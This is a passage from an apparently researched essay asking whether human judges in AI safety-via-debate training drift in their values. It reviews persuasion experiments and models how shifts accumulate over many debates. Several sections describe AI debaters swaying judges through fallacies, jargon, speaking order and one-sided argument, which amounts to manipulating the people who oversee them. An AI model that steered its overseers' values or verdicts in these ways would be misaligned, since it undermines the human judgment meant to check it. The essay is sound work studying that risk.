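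### Separating duty from consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring values in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One judged actions by moral duties, such as the duty not to harm anyone, and the other by their overall consequences. They then measured how strongly each kind of reasoning influenced participants' judgments.

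A woman who becomes more willing to accept harming one person to save several might care more about the people saved, or she might have become less troubled by causing harm. A single set of answers cannot show which of these changed. Lyu and colleagues separated the two with a method called process dissociation, which adds dilemmas in which the harm achieves little. For example, breaking someone's arm to stop a bombing sets duty against consequences, while breaking it to stop some graffiti is wrong by both standards.

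The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability C. If she does not, she rejects the harm out of duty with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. This gives two equations:

- When the harm does a lot of good, she rejects it with probability (1 − C) × D.
- When the harm does little good, she rejects it with probability C + (1 − C) × D.

C is the second probability minus the first, and D is the first probability divided by (1 − C). If she rejects 3 of 10 harms that do a lot of good and 7 of 10 that do little good, C is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and D is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

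Suppose she later rejects only 2 of the 10 harms that do a lot of good. If she rejects 8 of the others, C has risen to 0.6 and D is still 0.5, so she has come to care more about consequences. If she rejects only 6 of the others, C is still 0.4 but D has fallen to 0.33, so her sense of duty has weakened. A similar method could help show why a judge has started voting for payment to kidney donors.

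In their first study, Lyu and colleagues had 124 people answer 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, participants discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, before answering again. Two weeks later, they answered alone again. The table gives their average scores on a standardised scale. Scores at the start had a standard deviation of about 0.8 between people, so the chatbots moved people roughly one standard deviation toward the leaning they promoted.

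| Chatbot | Leaning measured | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Measured within each group, retention was about 72% for the duty leaning and 81% for the consequence leaning. The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from practice or from events between measurements. Comparing the two groups removes any change they shared, and retention was then about 57% for duty and 83% for consequences.

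These figures are higher than those for political opinions, but they cover two weeks instead of a month or more. Participants also saw the same 20 dilemmas all three times. Some may have remembered and repeated the answers they gave after talking to the chatbot, which would look like a lasting change in values.

The second study better shows whether the change spreads to other issues. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to the duty chatbot, the consequence chatbot or no chatbot. After the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including compulsory organ donation after death, mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The researchers estimated that the duty chatbot, by strengthening people's sense of duty, lowered agreement with 10 of the 11 policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale (0.43 for organ donation). They found no such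 effect for the consequence chatbot.

The duty chatbot lowered support both for policies that restrict freedom, such as government surveillance, and for policies that extend it, such as legal abortion. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with a stronger sense of duty are more reluctant to back any change that might do wrong, so they prefer to leave the law as it is. A judge who shifted this way might start to favour whichever debater defends the current law. The other chatbot had no consistent effect, possibly because people who care more about consequences can still disagree about what those consequences will be.

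The policy results depend on mediation analysis, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on people's sense of duty by the link between sense of duty and policy views. Random assignment supports that effect, but the link is only a correlation. People with a stronger sense of duty may differ in other ways, such as religion, that also affect their views on abortion or euthanasia.

In their first study, Lyu and colleagues retested people on the original dilemmas after two weeks and found signs that the change lasts. In their second, they asked different people about new policies in the same session as the conversations and found signs that the change spreads to new questions. Asking people about new policies several weeks after the conversations would be a much stronger test, and a fairly inexpensive one.

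### Influence without an instruction to persuade

In the experiments on political opinions and moral ratings, researchers told the AI system to change people's minds. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, gave no such instruction when they had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some participants talked with a version that had to defend one of these positions as long as it was tenable, and others with a version that was assigned no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The study had 616 participants in total.

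On a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far), the version defending "not far enough" moved people 0.96 points towards its position, compared with the control group. The version defending "too far" moved them 0.38 points towards "too far", and the version with no assigned position moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The researchers measured opinions only once, immediately after the conversation, and tested one topic with a model that OpenAI has since retired. The results therefore do not show whether the shifts last or how common they are on other topics.

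The difference between the two assigned positions could matter for debate training, in which one model often plays both debaters. GPT-4o argued less directly for "too far". When participants disagreed with that position, GPT-4o engaged with their reasons in about a quarter of conversations, compared with 83% when it defended "not far enough". The model may have been biased, or there may be fewer good arguments on one side. Either way, a judge could repeatedly hear a stronger case for the same side, although training both debaters to win might narrow the gap.

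People's impressions were a poor guide to how much their opinions had changed. Participants considered the AI more persuasive when it flattered or accommodated them, but Frantzi and colleagues found no link between this behaviour and how much opinions changed. Asking judges whether the debates have influenced them is therefore probably not enough to detect a change in their views.

### From conversations to verdicts

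Judges usually read a debate without taking part, which probably makes it less influential than a conversation of similar length. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message. Conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than these messages, so reading a message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A full debate is longer than 200 words, which could make up some of the difference.

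Judges also know that each debater is trying to win them over, whereas participants in the 2026 experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A warning seems to make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before an AI tried to change their views. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), messages that made people see a model as politically biased also made them rate it as less persuasive. Both findings concern a warning given shortly before a single conversation, and a judge may pay less attention to the same warning by the fiftieth debate.

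It is also unclear whether judges whose stated opinions change would reach different verdicts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Picking the winner of a debate is probably closer to stating an opinion than to signing a petition, but no one appears to have tested this. A developer who wants to detect drift would therefore need to record judges' stated views as well as their verdicts.

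All these participants heard only one side, so the results don't show whether an opponent's replies would cancel the effect. Studies of a single conversation also can't show what happens after many, though researchers have begun to collect suitable data. In *Talk2AI* (2026), people discussed the same topic with an AI system over four weeks.

The participants also never had to decide which of two debaters had argued better. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues came closest, because participants had to say whether an act was acceptable right after discussing it. Most of these experiments would therefore miss any effect that picking a winner has on a judge's views.

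## Whether hearing both sides protects a judge

Most participants in the persuasion experiments heard only one side. A debate judge always hears both, which is the best reason to doubt that judging debates causes much drift. If a case for paying kidney donors moves a judge 10 points towards payment, an equally good case against payment should move her 10 points back.

The argument that hearing both sides protects a judge has three premises. The two sides must be equally persuasive to her. Each debater must challenge the assumptions behind the other's case, because nothing cancels an assumption they share. And picking a winner must not change her views, since she does it after the last speech and neither debater responds to it.

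The premises don't have to hold exactly. If the case for payment moves her 12 points and the case against it moves her back 10, the debate leaves a shift of 2 points, a sixth of what the stronger case would have caused alone. Over many debates, these remaining shifts will also tend to cancel if they are equally likely to favour either side, so the main concern is an advantage that consistently favours the same side.

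Supporters of debate want false claims to cancel out and sound ones to keep their influence on the judge. If everything cancelled, each debate would leave the judge exactly where she started, and the developer would learn nothing new from her verdict.

### Debates compared with a single adviser

There is good evidence that hearing an opponent helps judges on factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the US, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, chosen at random.

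After debates, the share of correct answers rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%.

How often judges changed their answers bears more directly on cancelling. Judges with mainstream views did so in 24% of debates and 38% of single-adviser sessions. They gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. For sceptical judges, the difference in answer changes was smaller (28% against 35%) and could be chance. When a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge gave in about half the time. Adding an opponent therefore reduced answer changes by over a third among mainstream judges, the group it helped most, and the remaining changes were more often towards the correct answer.

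These judges averaged about nine debates each, so the data might show whether earlier debates affected later verdicts. The main analyses account for some judges being more accurate than others, but they do not compare a judge's early debates with her later ones. Rahman and colleagues have released their data, so this would be easy to check, although nine debates about masks and vaccines could reveal little about values.

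The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues covered unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. After a session with a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident. The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage slightly, because the debate group started 10 points lower. Someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a group that starts at 41% will tend to rise on a second attempt even if the arguments are useless. The study's 507 human judgments are also spread over five conditions, so each figure comes from only a fraction of them.

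Another group read a debate on one claim and then answered a different question about the same topic. For instance, after a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they might be asked what kind of flight crashed in 2000. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is inconclusive. Although carry-over would be welcome for factual questions, a similar effect on judges' answers to questions about values would be a sign of drift.

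Each person judged only one debate, so the study could not show one debate affecting the next. Both studies used questions with known answers, which may be why an opponent helped. Rahman and colleagues found that debaters mostly countered each other with conflicting evidence and rarely appealed to emotion. An opponent in the kidney debate can use conflicting evidence to counter claims about transplant numbers, but not claims about how to weigh welfare against pressure.

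### When one side argues better

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used 145 questions without an answer key. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who badly needs to pass. They first asked four language models each question repeatedly, in different words, to establish which answer each model favoured. The models then debated each other in front of an AI judge, taking both sides in turn. All four were more persuasive when they defended the answer they already favoured.

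Having one model play both debaters removes differences in general skill, which were large in this study (the ratings imply that GPT-o3 would beat Claude Sonnet 4 about 64% of the time). It does not remove an advantage for the answer that the model favours. The models favoured obeying the law whenever it conflicted with keeping a promise, so a judge who read many such debates would see the better case made for the law each time and might come to care less about promises.

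A less worrying explanation is that the AI judge shared the debaters' opinions. When both sides wrote their speeches simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer to a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever model was defending it. Carro and colleagues also had another model compare individual arguments without telling it which answer the debater favoured. It rated arguments against the debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant, which would be surprising if models simply argued better for what they favour. Human judges who disagree with one another would provide a fairer test.

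Debaters can also sway judges through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story, in which two AI debaters accused different suspects. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. The rewritten side might argue at greater length, use jargon, commit logical fallacies or make an early claim meant to influence how readers took the rest. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it accused the real culprit. A debater who would otherwise win half the time would therefore win about 59%. The uncertainty range for the shift is 2.9 to 14.2 points, and the study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

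Having an opponent did not protect these judges, but this is a weaker test than it seems of whether the two sides' tricks cancel out. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or mock the jargon. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models. In training, debaters could rebut each other's tricks or copy them, and either response might cancel the tricks' effect.

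Judges may well be less swayed by a biased side when they recognize the bias. The 30% of participants who identified the biased side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Speaking order might matter even more. People named the real culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. However, the true accusation always came first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may just have been easier. In a 2025 experiment with an AI judge, Carro and colleagues found instead that the second speaker had the advantage when debaters took turns. Randomising who speaks first easily neutralises either bias over a long run of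 debates, but the bias becomes a problem if, say, the debater in favour of payment always opens.

### Assumptions that neither debater attacks

Even perfectly matched debaters could move a judge if they share an assumption. What follows is an argument and not an experimental finding.

In the kidney debate, both sides argue by adding up benefits and harms. Some people think that selling parts of the body is wrong whatever the consequences, but a judge might read fifty debates about kidneys without seeing anyone defend that view.

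A real strength of zero-sum debate is that each side has a motive to attack any assumption that favours the other. The debater against payment therefore has every reason to argue that counting costs and benefits is the wrong approach. But making this argument undercuts the debater's own figures on exploitation, and under a tight word limit it means leaving something else out. If most judges in the pool already think in terms of costs and benefits, the argument may lose. Training could then settle on debates in which both sides argue in those terms.

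The shared assumption might favor neither side in debates about kidneys, with half the verdicts going each way, and still change the judge. After a year of comparing totals, she may also compare them in other decisions, such as whether to break a promise because slightly more people would gain. The method Lyu and colleagues used could detect this change, but her verdicts on kidneys might not show it.

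This argument is weakest where judges are open to having an assumption challenged. A debater who happens to raise the challenge will win, and training will make it more common. Assumptions that the judges already hold are the most likely to survive, so debates would more often strengthen an existing habit of thought than create a new one. A developer could test this by randomly assigning judges either to debates where both sides argue from consequences or to debates where one side argues from duties. The developer would then give both groups dilemmas on unrelated subjects to see whether they had come to reason differently.

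### The effect of picking a winner

The remaining premise is that giving a verdict does not change the judge's views. Choosing an option can make people value it more, and older research suggests that defending a position makes people believe it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested the second effect on people who should be good at resisting it. They surveyed 473 contestants from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare.

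By the end of those 15 minutes, the two sides already disagreed. Contestants defending the motion thought facts helpful to it were about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Everyone then spent an hour hearing both sides. If opposing arguments cancel each other out, the gaps should have closed. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points and the gap in confidence widened to about 8, but neither change was large enough to be sure of. The contestants could list more arguments for the other side than before, so they had listened. Multiplying the reward for accurate answers by ten also made no clear difference.

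The contestants' values seem to have changed less. The study's closest measure of such a change was how they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one linked to a side of the motion. Their own side barely affected the split before the debate, and afterwards it made a difference of only about a quarter of a step on a nine-step scale.

Unlike a debater, a judge picks a side only after hearing both and usually does not have to defend it. Schwardmann and colleagues found that part of the effect came from people putting more work into arguments for their own side. A judge does some of that work if she has to write out her reasons rather than just click on a winner. Asking her to write down the loser's best argument as well might reduce the effect.

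The competitions also had adjudicators, whose role is much closer to a judge's. At the two online events, the adjudicators' factual beliefs before the debate fell between those of the two sides, as one would expect of people with no stake in the result. The researchers did not ask about those beliefs again after the verdicts, although a before-and-after comparison would have been more relevant here.

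If a verdict does commit a judge to a position, the effect would probably appear in later debates. A judge who voted against payment in March may do so again in April just to be consistent. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues graded with consistency in mind in the same way.

But taking a side doesn't always entrench people. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view on issues such as postal voting. Most argued with an AI chatbot that took the opposite side, and 58 wrote an essay alone. People who defended their own view against the chatbot rated the two sides more similarly afterwards, by about a third of a standard deviation, although the researchers had expected them to become more entrenched. They also moved further towards the opposing position than people who defended their own view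 in an essay, but so few people wrote essays that the size of this difference is uncertain.

The two results may be compatible. Contestants at a debating competition face opponents of roughly their own ability, whereas participants in the study by Zhu and colleagues probably faced a better debater than themselves. Defending a side may therefore have a modest effect that a much stronger opponent can outweigh. But none of these people were judging someone else's debate, so the size of the effect on a judge is unknown.

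### Political views after balanced discussion

Deliberative polls come closer to testing whether balanced arguments leave political views unchanged. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. One of the largest, America in One Room, brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A politically mixed committee checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants discussed five policy areas in groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts with a range of opinions.

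In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed these people for more than a year. They scored participants' views on 26 proposals that sharply divided Democrats and Republicans, with 0 as the most liberal answer and 10 as the most conservative.

| Policy area | Before | Right after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
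| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

Participants' average views moved by a point or more on immigration and foreign policy over the weekend, while those of a control group that did not attend hardly changed. The balanced arguments therefore did not simply cancel out. This need not mean that anything went wrong, since people may have learned relevant facts, or one side may have had the better arguments on some issues. Views moved left in four areas and right on the economy, so a general political slant in the event is not an obvious explanation. But a developer can't assume that judges' average views will stay the same just because every debate gives both sides equal space.

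Democrats and Republicans also ended up closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. This is evidence against a different worry, that people who hear both sides take in only what suits them and become more extreme. Schwardmann and colleagues cite laboratory and Twitter experiments in which that did happen. In a judge pool, though, convergence creates its own problem, because the reward can also change when judges disagree less.

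Ten months later, most of the shift in participants' views had disappeared, with less than a third remaining on immigration. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group, several days of intensive political discussion appeared to have had no lasting effect on average policy views. This is probably the most reassuring result for anyone worried about drift. However, a bitter election campaign was under way by then and may have pulled people back towards their parties, so judges might keep more of a shift in a quieter year.

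A year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and in how they actually voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater engagement with politics. A survey of policy opinions alone would have missed these differences.

The participants in Dallas also had ten months to return to their usual friends and news before anyone asked for their policy views again. If a judge reads a debate every week, a shift in the judge's views after one debate has only seven days to fade before the next.

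## How the effects of many debates add up

Suppose each debate about payment for kidneys moves a judge 3 points towards supporting payment on a 100-point scale, and some of that shift remains when she reads the next debate. Over a year, the remaining shifts might keep adding up, or they might add up for a few months and then level off. Each shift might instead fade so quickly that she stays close to where she started. Or she might tire of the debaters and begin to resist them, so that later debates move her less or even push her the other way.

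The evidence on which of these happens is indirect. It comes from a few studies in which people talked with AI systems several times, and from research on court judges whose rulings changed over the years. A simple model helps show what to look for in this evidence.

### A model of weekly debates

Let u be the distance in points between the judge's view right after a debate and her starting view. By the following week she has kept a share r of that shift, and the next debate adds k points. So each week u becomes r × u + k.

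In the experiments on political opinions by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the change remained after a month. If a judge loses the same share of her remaining shift every week, r is the fourth root of 0.4, or about 0.795, so she loses about a fifth each week. *Deep canvassing using AI*, a study of conversations about immigration with 1,111 Americans, reports a similar rate, with 30% to 40% of the effect remaining after five weeks. Nobody has measured k for debates, so three points is a guess. It is about a third of the average shift after a one-sided political conversation, on the assumption that the opposing debater cancels the rest.

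With these numbers, the first debate moves the judge 3 points. A week later, 2.4 of those points remain, so the second debate brings her to 5.4 and the third to 7.3. Each step is smaller than the one before because a larger shift loses more points in a week. The shift stops growing when the weekly loss equals the 3 points each debate adds, which happens when 0.205 × u = 3, at about 14.6 points. In general, the ceiling is k ÷ (1 − r).

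She covers 60% of that distance in the first month and 94% in three months. After that, her shift varies between 14.6 points just after a debate and 11.6 just before the next one. A year of debates therefore moves her about five times as far as a single debate, and a second year moves her no further. If she stopped judging, the shift would fade to 5.8 points after a month and less than 1 point after three, which would barely count as value drift.

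Other values of r and k produce the other outcomes. The table gives the judge's shift in points, right after the debate in question.

| Assumption | After 4 debates | After 12 debates | After 52 debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts never fade | 12.0 | 36.0 | 156.0 |
| 40% of a shift remains after a month | 8.8 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| Shifts fade completely within a week | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 40% remains, and each push is 5% weaker than the last | 8.0 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
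| 40% remains, and from the fifth debate on each push is 1 point the other way | 8.8 | −2.7 | −4.9 |

If shifts never faded, the judge's position would pass the end of the scale within a year, so that assumption can't hold for long. If mild boredom makes each push just 5% weaker than the last, the judge's shift peaks at just under 10 points after two months and has almost vanished by the end of the year.

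All of these cases assume the pushes have a consistent direction. If the better debater is equally likely to argue for or against payment, each push is +3 or −3 points at random. The average shift across many judges is then zero, but individual judges still move away from their starting views. The standard deviation of their shifts settles at k ÷ √(1 − r²), or about 4.9 points, so at any time roughly a third of the judges would be more than 5 points from where they started. A slight imbalance moves the average only a little. If 60% of the debates push towards payment and 40% push against it, the average shift levels off at 2.9 points.

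Random pushes largely cancel out in the pool's average only if the judges read different debates. If all 200 judges read the same debate each week, they all receive the same push, and the pool's average would wander with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, compared with about 0.35 points if each judge's pushes are independent. A developer can largely avoid this by giving the judges different debates on the same question, although the pushes would still be correlated if one side had found a technique that works on most people.

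The number of debates matters at least as much as how quickly their effects fade. A judge who read one every working day, with a push of 3 points each time, would level off at 67 points. That figure is implausibly high, because five debates on one question in a week would probably not each have as much effect as the first, and someone who already agrees has less room to move. But a judge might see even more debates than this, since Irving and Askell's upper estimate of roughly a thousand short interactions per person would mean about 20 a week for a year. Spreading them over many subjects would reduce the effect on any single opinion, but it would do less to protect a general value, such as the weight a judge gives to welfare, if the debates kept appealing to it.

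### The part that may not fade

The low ceiling depends mainly on the assumption that every shift eventually fades completely. If 10% of each shift were permanent and the rest faded as before, a judge would keep 46% of a single shift after one month and about 10% after ten months. These figures are fairly close to the 40% and 14% in the follow-ups on political opinions.

The permanent part adds 0.3 points a week without limit. After a year it reaches 15.6 points, and another 13.2 points are still fading and being replaced, for a total of 28.8. If the judge then stops, the 13.2 points fade and the 15.6 remain. A follow-up after one month could easily miss a permanent tenth, even though that tenth would determine whether a year of judging causes lasting drift.

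Even if the lasting part of each push halved every year, the total shift would still be about 11 points at the end of the first year. If the pushes instead go in random directions, their lasting parts mostly cancel out, leaving judges spread by only about 2 points after a year. A small lasting effect is therefore mainly a concern where one side keeps having the advantage.

There is some evidence that attitude changes on the kidney question itself fade slowly. For a thesis, Sheen (2025) had people discuss legal kidney markets and free trade with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI system. The chatbot appealed to consequences, duties or emotion, or told stories. All four approaches changed attitudes at first. After seven weeks, only the stories still had a detectable effect, but when Sheen combined all the approaches, some change was still present after eighteen weeks. If attitude changes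 faded at the constant weekly rate in the model, less than 2% of the original shift would have remained by then, which would be very hard to detect.

Eighteen weeks is far from permanent, and the participants heard only one side. The result for stories is still worth developers' attention, because a debater who describes a particular patient waiting for a kidney may have a more lasting effect on the judge than one who cites transplant figures, even without winning more verdicts.

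### Several conversations with the same AI

The other large assumption is that the fiftieth debate changes a judge's values as much as the first. To test this, researchers have to bring the same judges back for many debates.

*Talk2AI* did so with 770 Italian adults, who each had four weekly conversations with an AI system. The researchers assigned each participant one of four models and one subject: climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their views. The model then replied to ten messages, with hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and keep the participant on the subject. After every conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

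In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), most people's opinions stayed close to where they started. Those who began highly convinced rarely became much less so, and people who did change their opinions usually moved only to a neighbouring part of the scale. Yet many of the same people said that the conversations had changed their opinions a good deal. Carrillo and colleagues interpret these reports as a feeling of having been influenced, which need not involve a lasting change of view.

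This is evidence against large effects accumulating week after week, but it does not rule out the modest accumulation in the model. Carrillo and colleagues show stability mainly by tracking people's movement among five broad bands of the scale. With k at 3 and r at 0.795, a person's shift would grow by 5.8 points between the first conversation and the fourth. Someone whose conviction fell from 75 to 69 would still be in the same band, and an individual's ratings typically changed by about 10 points from one week to the next anyway. The researchers also didn't ask about conviction until after the first conversation, so the data don't include any drop during it.

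The conversations also differed from debates in that nobody told the models to argue for a particular conclusion, so there may have been no consistent influence to add up. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations. Those who found the AI tiresome may have been more likely to leave, which would make the study understate resistance.

The study's most useful result for debate judges may be how much people differed. Measured traits and features of the conversations explained 17% of the variation in self-reported opinion change. Adding stable differences between people raised that to 55%. People who trusted language models more reported more change. If debate judges differ as much, an average push of 3 points per debate could mean that half of them receive no push and the other half receive 6 points. The first half would not move, and the second would level off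 at about 29 points.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they rated four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then rated new items without help. The share of their messages that expressed agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last.

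Most of that rise came in the first two weeks, and the later change could be chance. This fits agreement levelling off, although three sessions are too few to be sure. The measurement is also rough. Rani and colleagues searched the transcripts for phrases such as "you're right", and one of their charts gives the starting figure as 23.0%. More agreement also may not mean more deference. The researchers had removed the items on which the chatbot was wrong, so participants may have learned that it was reliable. Participants also questioned the chatbot slightly more by the end.

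The accuracy scores weakly suggest that the harm to people's judgement after talking with the chatbot had largely worn off by the next session. On new items that participants rated straight after a conversation, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. On items they rated at the start of a session, before using the chatbot, the drop was only 6.8 points and could be due to chance. The harm may have come from reliance on the chatbot or from tiredness. A group doing the same task without AI could have separated the two, but the study had none.

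Google DeepMind ran a larger trial with a tighter schedule. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model had access to their earlier conversations, another group's had a profile from a questionnaire, and a third group's had neither.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the model with each session, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Closeness, for example, rose by about 0.6 points over the five days, on a scale where the average rating was around 4.2. Personalisation mostly made no difference to these trends. The analysis fitted a straight line through the five sessions, so we cannot tell from it whether the effects were already levelling off.

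Of these three studies, only the one by Akbulut and colleagues measured anything close to values. Before the first session and after the last, they asked participants what it is acceptable for people in general to do with chatbots. By the end, participants were more accepting of seeking friendship from chatbots (by 0.47 points) and of sharing intimate information with them (by 0.74). These views about how people should behave changed even though the conversations were not meant to change them. Similarly, a judge might come to think it normal to leave hard moral questions to AI systems without ever reading a debate about whether people should.

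But the trial had no comparison group that didn't use AI, so being asked the same questions twice may explain some of the change. The researchers also didn't check whether the change lasted beyond the week. Rani and colleagues measured beliefs about facts. *Talk2AI* measured conviction on subjects that mix facts with policy, and how much of a hypothetical 100 euros people would give to a relevant charity rather than keep. So none of the three studies can show whether repeated contact changes how someone weighs welfare against pressure on the poor.

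### Growing trust and growing resistance

Participants in the DeepMind trial came to see their adviser as more competent. If judges come to see debaters the same way, later debates could influence them more than early ones, and the model's ceiling would then rise over time. Experience can also reduce the debaters' influence when it reveals their mistakes.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how an AI's track record affects people's agreement with it over repeated rounds of factual questions. People agreed 90% of the time with AI persuaders that had a consistently helpful record and 55% of the time with those that had a mixed record. Agreement with the helpful ones was already 83% in the early rounds, and the rise from there could be due to chance. The researchers take this to mean that people start with high trust in AI and can mainly lose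 it, though one exploratory comparison suggested that a good record helps.

When two debaters give opposing answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong. Judges who regularly learn the right answers should therefore become warier of debaters, and k should fall. But no one ever tells a judge that the more fluent debater was wrong about how to weigh welfare against pressure, so misplaced trust in fluent arguments could last through a whole year of debates. Mixing in factual debates and showing judges the answers afterwards might help, but it is unknown whether wariness learned on factual questions carries over to moral ones.

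Some people resist persuasion from the start. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave 266 people one controversial topic each, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Participants either argued about it with a chatbot that took a position or read a fixed statement. Their opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's position shifted considerably towards theirs. The effect on people looks much weaker than the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the chatbot gave way. A debater in training can't give way like this, because it is rewarded only for winning, so the study probably understates how hard a debater would push. Each person also took part in only one session, so the study can't show whether resistance grows over repeated debates.

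In the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, some participants did become more resistant. The researchers classed 12% as starting out open to the chatbot's help and becoming more critical of it, 27% as moving from scepticism to confidence, and 21% as becoming dependent. The boundaries between these groups are unclear, as the paper quotes the same remarks from the same participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence. Still, a pool of judges would probably include people moving in each direction, and a single value of k for everyone would not reflect this.

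Repetition can also have an effect that does not depend on trust. Rani and colleagues cite research on the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a claim as more accurate after encountering it several times, because familiar claims are easier to process. Knowing the subject does not reliably prevent this. A judge of fifty debates about kidney sales will hear "most sellers would be poor" fifty times, but she will hear the other side's usual claims just as often, so much of the effect should cancel. The effect would not cancel for an assumption both debaters share, which she would hear twice in every debate. The research concerns factual claims, however, so it does not establish that familiarity also makes moral principles more convincing.

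### Court judges over the years

Court judges are the closest real-world counterpart to debate judges, since they often spend decades hearing two opposing sides and picking a winner. Their votes are public, so researchers can look for changes in them over much longer periods than any AI experiment has covered.

From 1976, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught economics to serving American judges in an intensive two-to-three-week course, according to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*. By 1999, almost half of federal judges had attended. To isolate the course's effect, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared the same judges' decisions before and after they attended, using published appeals court opinions and a million criminal sentences.

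Ash and colleagues reported in a 2022 version of the work that, after the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed more or longer prison sentences. Judges who chose to study economics might have been changing anyway, but this is less likely because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and had more applicants than places, which it gave out in order of application. The places were still not randomly assigned.

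The timing supports the view that the course caused the change. An earlier draft, which The Intercept (2018) quoted, describes a "sharp and sudden increase" in votes against federal labour and environmental agencies after judges attended it. A slow political trend would have produced a gradual change.

Ash and colleagues reported in a 2017 draft that after the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion over sentencing in 2005, judges who had taken the course gave sentences 20%, or 10 months, longer than judges who had not. All the courses in the study took place at least five years before that ruling. If the course caused the difference, its effect must have lasted for years, far longer than an effect that loses a fifth of its size every week could. But because the judges took the course before the ruling, the result depends on comparing them with judges who never took it, and the two groups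 may differ in other ways.

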